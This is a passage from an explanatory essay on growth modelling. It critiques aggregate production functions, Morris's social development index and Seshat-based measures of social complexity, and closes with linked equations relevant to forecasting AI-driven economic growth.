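These formulas also assume that an economy has a single quantity of capital, although capital includes things as different as blast furnaces and barbers' chairs. The economist Franklin Fisher worked out when the production functions of separate firms can be combined into one for the whole economy. Even if every firm has constant returns to scale and workers move to wherever they add most, firms' technologies can differ only in how much each machine counts for, so that one firm's lathe counts as, say, two of another's in every use. Different kinds of workers can be added up only if all firms hire them in the same proportions, and different goods only if all firms produce the same mix, so even a town with a bakery and a steelworks doesn't meet these conditions.

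Yet Cobb-Douglas functions often fit national data extremely well. Jesus Felipe and John McCombie, in *The Aggregate Production Function and the Measurement of Technical Change* (2013), argue that this good fit proves nothing about technology. National accounts measure output in money, so it equals what workers and owners receive:

output = wage × labour + rate of profit × capital

If capital's share of income, s, stays constant, the growth rates must satisfy

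growth of output = s × (growth of profit rate + growth of capital) + (1 − s) × (growth of wages + growth of labour)

This is the Cobb-Douglas equation for growth, with the growth of wages and profit rates in place of technology. In the earlier growth-accounting example, output grew by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital received 30% of income. With constant shares, wages rise by 2% a year and the profit rate falls by 1%. Their weighted average is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 points, which equals the Solow residual. If wages and profit rates follow smooth trends, a Cobb-Douglas function will therefore fit the data regardless of how firms actually produce their output.

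In 1974, Anwar Shaikh invented an economy whose data points spelled HUMBUG on a graph of output per worker against capital per worker, and showed that Solow's method still produced an almost perfect fit to a Cobb-Douglas function. Solow replied that his method had never been a test of the function, because it lets technology take whatever value makes the equation balance. When he fitted Shaikh's data with technology improving at a steady rate, the function explained almost none of the variation.

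Solow's reply shows that some tests can fail, but Felipe and McCombie can answer that his test only checks whether wages and profits moved smoothly. The criticism is strongest against studies that rely on a good fit to aggregate data measured in money, and much weaker against estimates based on physical quantities, such as coal burned per horsepower-hour or transistors per chip. It also doesn't easily explain why Kümmel, and Ayres and Warr, found elasticities for energy that are far from its share of income. But their functions still have to satisfy Fisher's conditions, and almost certainly don't.

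Defenders of aggregate production functions mostly accept that the conditions fail. Solow regarded the function as an illuminating story or a handy way to organise data, and thought economists should drop it when it stops working. Fisher simulated economies that broke his conditions and found that a Cobb-Douglas function still predicted wages well as long as labour's share of income stayed roughly constant. He concluded that the steady share made the function work, rather than the other way round.

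This matters for forecasts about AI because AI might change labour's share. If machines take over many tasks, the main reason simple functions have worked so far could disappear. Models that describe separate tasks, such as Jones and Tonetti's, handle this better, though they still combine dissimilar tasks with a single elasticity.

The elasticity can also change when economists add firms together. In 1955 Hendrik Houthakker showed that many production units, each using inputs in fixed proportions, can add up to a Cobb-Douglas economy if their efficiencies follow a particular statistical pattern. Each unit has an elasticity of 0, but the whole economy has an elasticity of 1. So an elasticity measured in one factory may not hold for a country.

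### Measuring whole societies with one number

Some historians have tried to measure societies directly instead of adding up their inputs. In *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), the archaeologist Ian Morris used an index of social development he had built to compare the most developed parts of East and West since the end of the ice age. The index combines energy capture per person, the size of the largest city, the ability to wage war, and information technology. The highest value for each part in the year 2000 earns 250 points, so the maximum total is 1,000. The West scored 906 that year and the East 565.

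The index gives each part the same maximum score, but their influence on the total varies through history. In the year 1 the West scored about 43 points, of which 34 came from energy and 9 from the city of Rome. War and information technology together added less than one point, because Roman legions and scrolls score almost nothing compared with nuclear weapons and computers. Before modern times the index mostly measures energy use, so it can't provide independent evidence that energy drove development.

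Morris's index also adds its parts together, which treats them as perfect substitutes. In 2000, the East earned the full 250 points for Tokyo's size and only about 12 for war-making. If Morris had multiplied the parts instead, ancient societies would have scored almost nothing, and neither choice is obviously right. Many of his estimates are informed guesses, so the index is useful for judging roughly when one region led another only if the gap is larger than the errors. Morris explains the leads mainly by geography, which isn't part of the index.

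The weights in a combined formula can be derived from data. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues published an analysis of 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years, using the Seshat databank, which codes historical evidence in a standard form. They combined 51 variables into nine measures, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these measures that captured the most variation. That sum captured about three-quarters of it. Larger societies also tended to have officials, roads, written texts and coins.

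This result is notable because the regions had varying degrees of contact and could have developed very differently. But several of the nine measures are about size, so it is not surprising that those rise together. Jaeweon Shin and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the data and found that the remaining variation also had a pattern, which a single number does not show. Societies first grew in size, then improved their ways of handling information and exchange, and only then grew much further.

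Other critics question how Seshat codes its data. In 2019 a team using Seshat reported in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods arose after societies became complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the result depended on treating missing evidence about such beliefs as evidence that they were absent, and the team retracted the paper in 2021. The mistake did not involve the nine measures, but they also rely on records that are scarcest for small, early societies.

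Traits that rise together along one dimension also don't necessarily cause one another. Children's height, weight and shoe size, for example, all increase as the children get older. To look for causes, Turchin and colleagues (2022) tested 17 possible drivers of social complexity and found the most support for farming and for military technology such as cavalry and iron weapons. The databank mostly covers societies from before the industrial revolution, so it can't show whether the same drivers explain modern growth.

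### Several equations instead of one

Different questions therefore need different formulas.

| Question | Suitable formula |
|---|---|
| Are forecasts of output, energy and population consistent? | Kaya's identity |
| How much computing could a power supply support? | Sharma's product |
| What would a small change in one input do to output? | Cobb-Douglas, or Hulten's theorem |
| What would a severe shortage or a hundredfold increase do? | CES, with an elasticity for the right period |
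| Will growth speed up? | Equations for ideas and investment, with feedback |
| Which of two past societies was larger and more organised? | Morris's index or Seshat's main dimension |

The nearest thing to one formula for growth is a small set of linked equations:

output = A × F(capital, labour, energy)

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

growth of capital = investment − wear and tear

F can be a CES function, and R is the number of researchers, whether people or machines. In the energy account, energy has a large weight in F, and in the bottleneck account, the elasticity of substitution between inputs is low. The ideas account relies on the second equation, while the intelligence account depends on whether machines can supply both R and labour. Because output funds research and investment, the equations include a feedback that simply multiplying the drivers leaves out. The AI growth models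 by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues and by Jones and Tonetti follow this pattern, though they divide the inputs differently.

Institutions have no equation of their own, but they affect how much people invest, how many do research and how quickly firms adopt new technology. Modellers usually treat all of these as fixed numbers or as the choices of a well-informed planner. That simplification is reasonable over a few years of ordinary growth but poor for an AI boom, because voters who block data centres, or companies rich enough to influence the law, would change those numbers in response to the growth itself.
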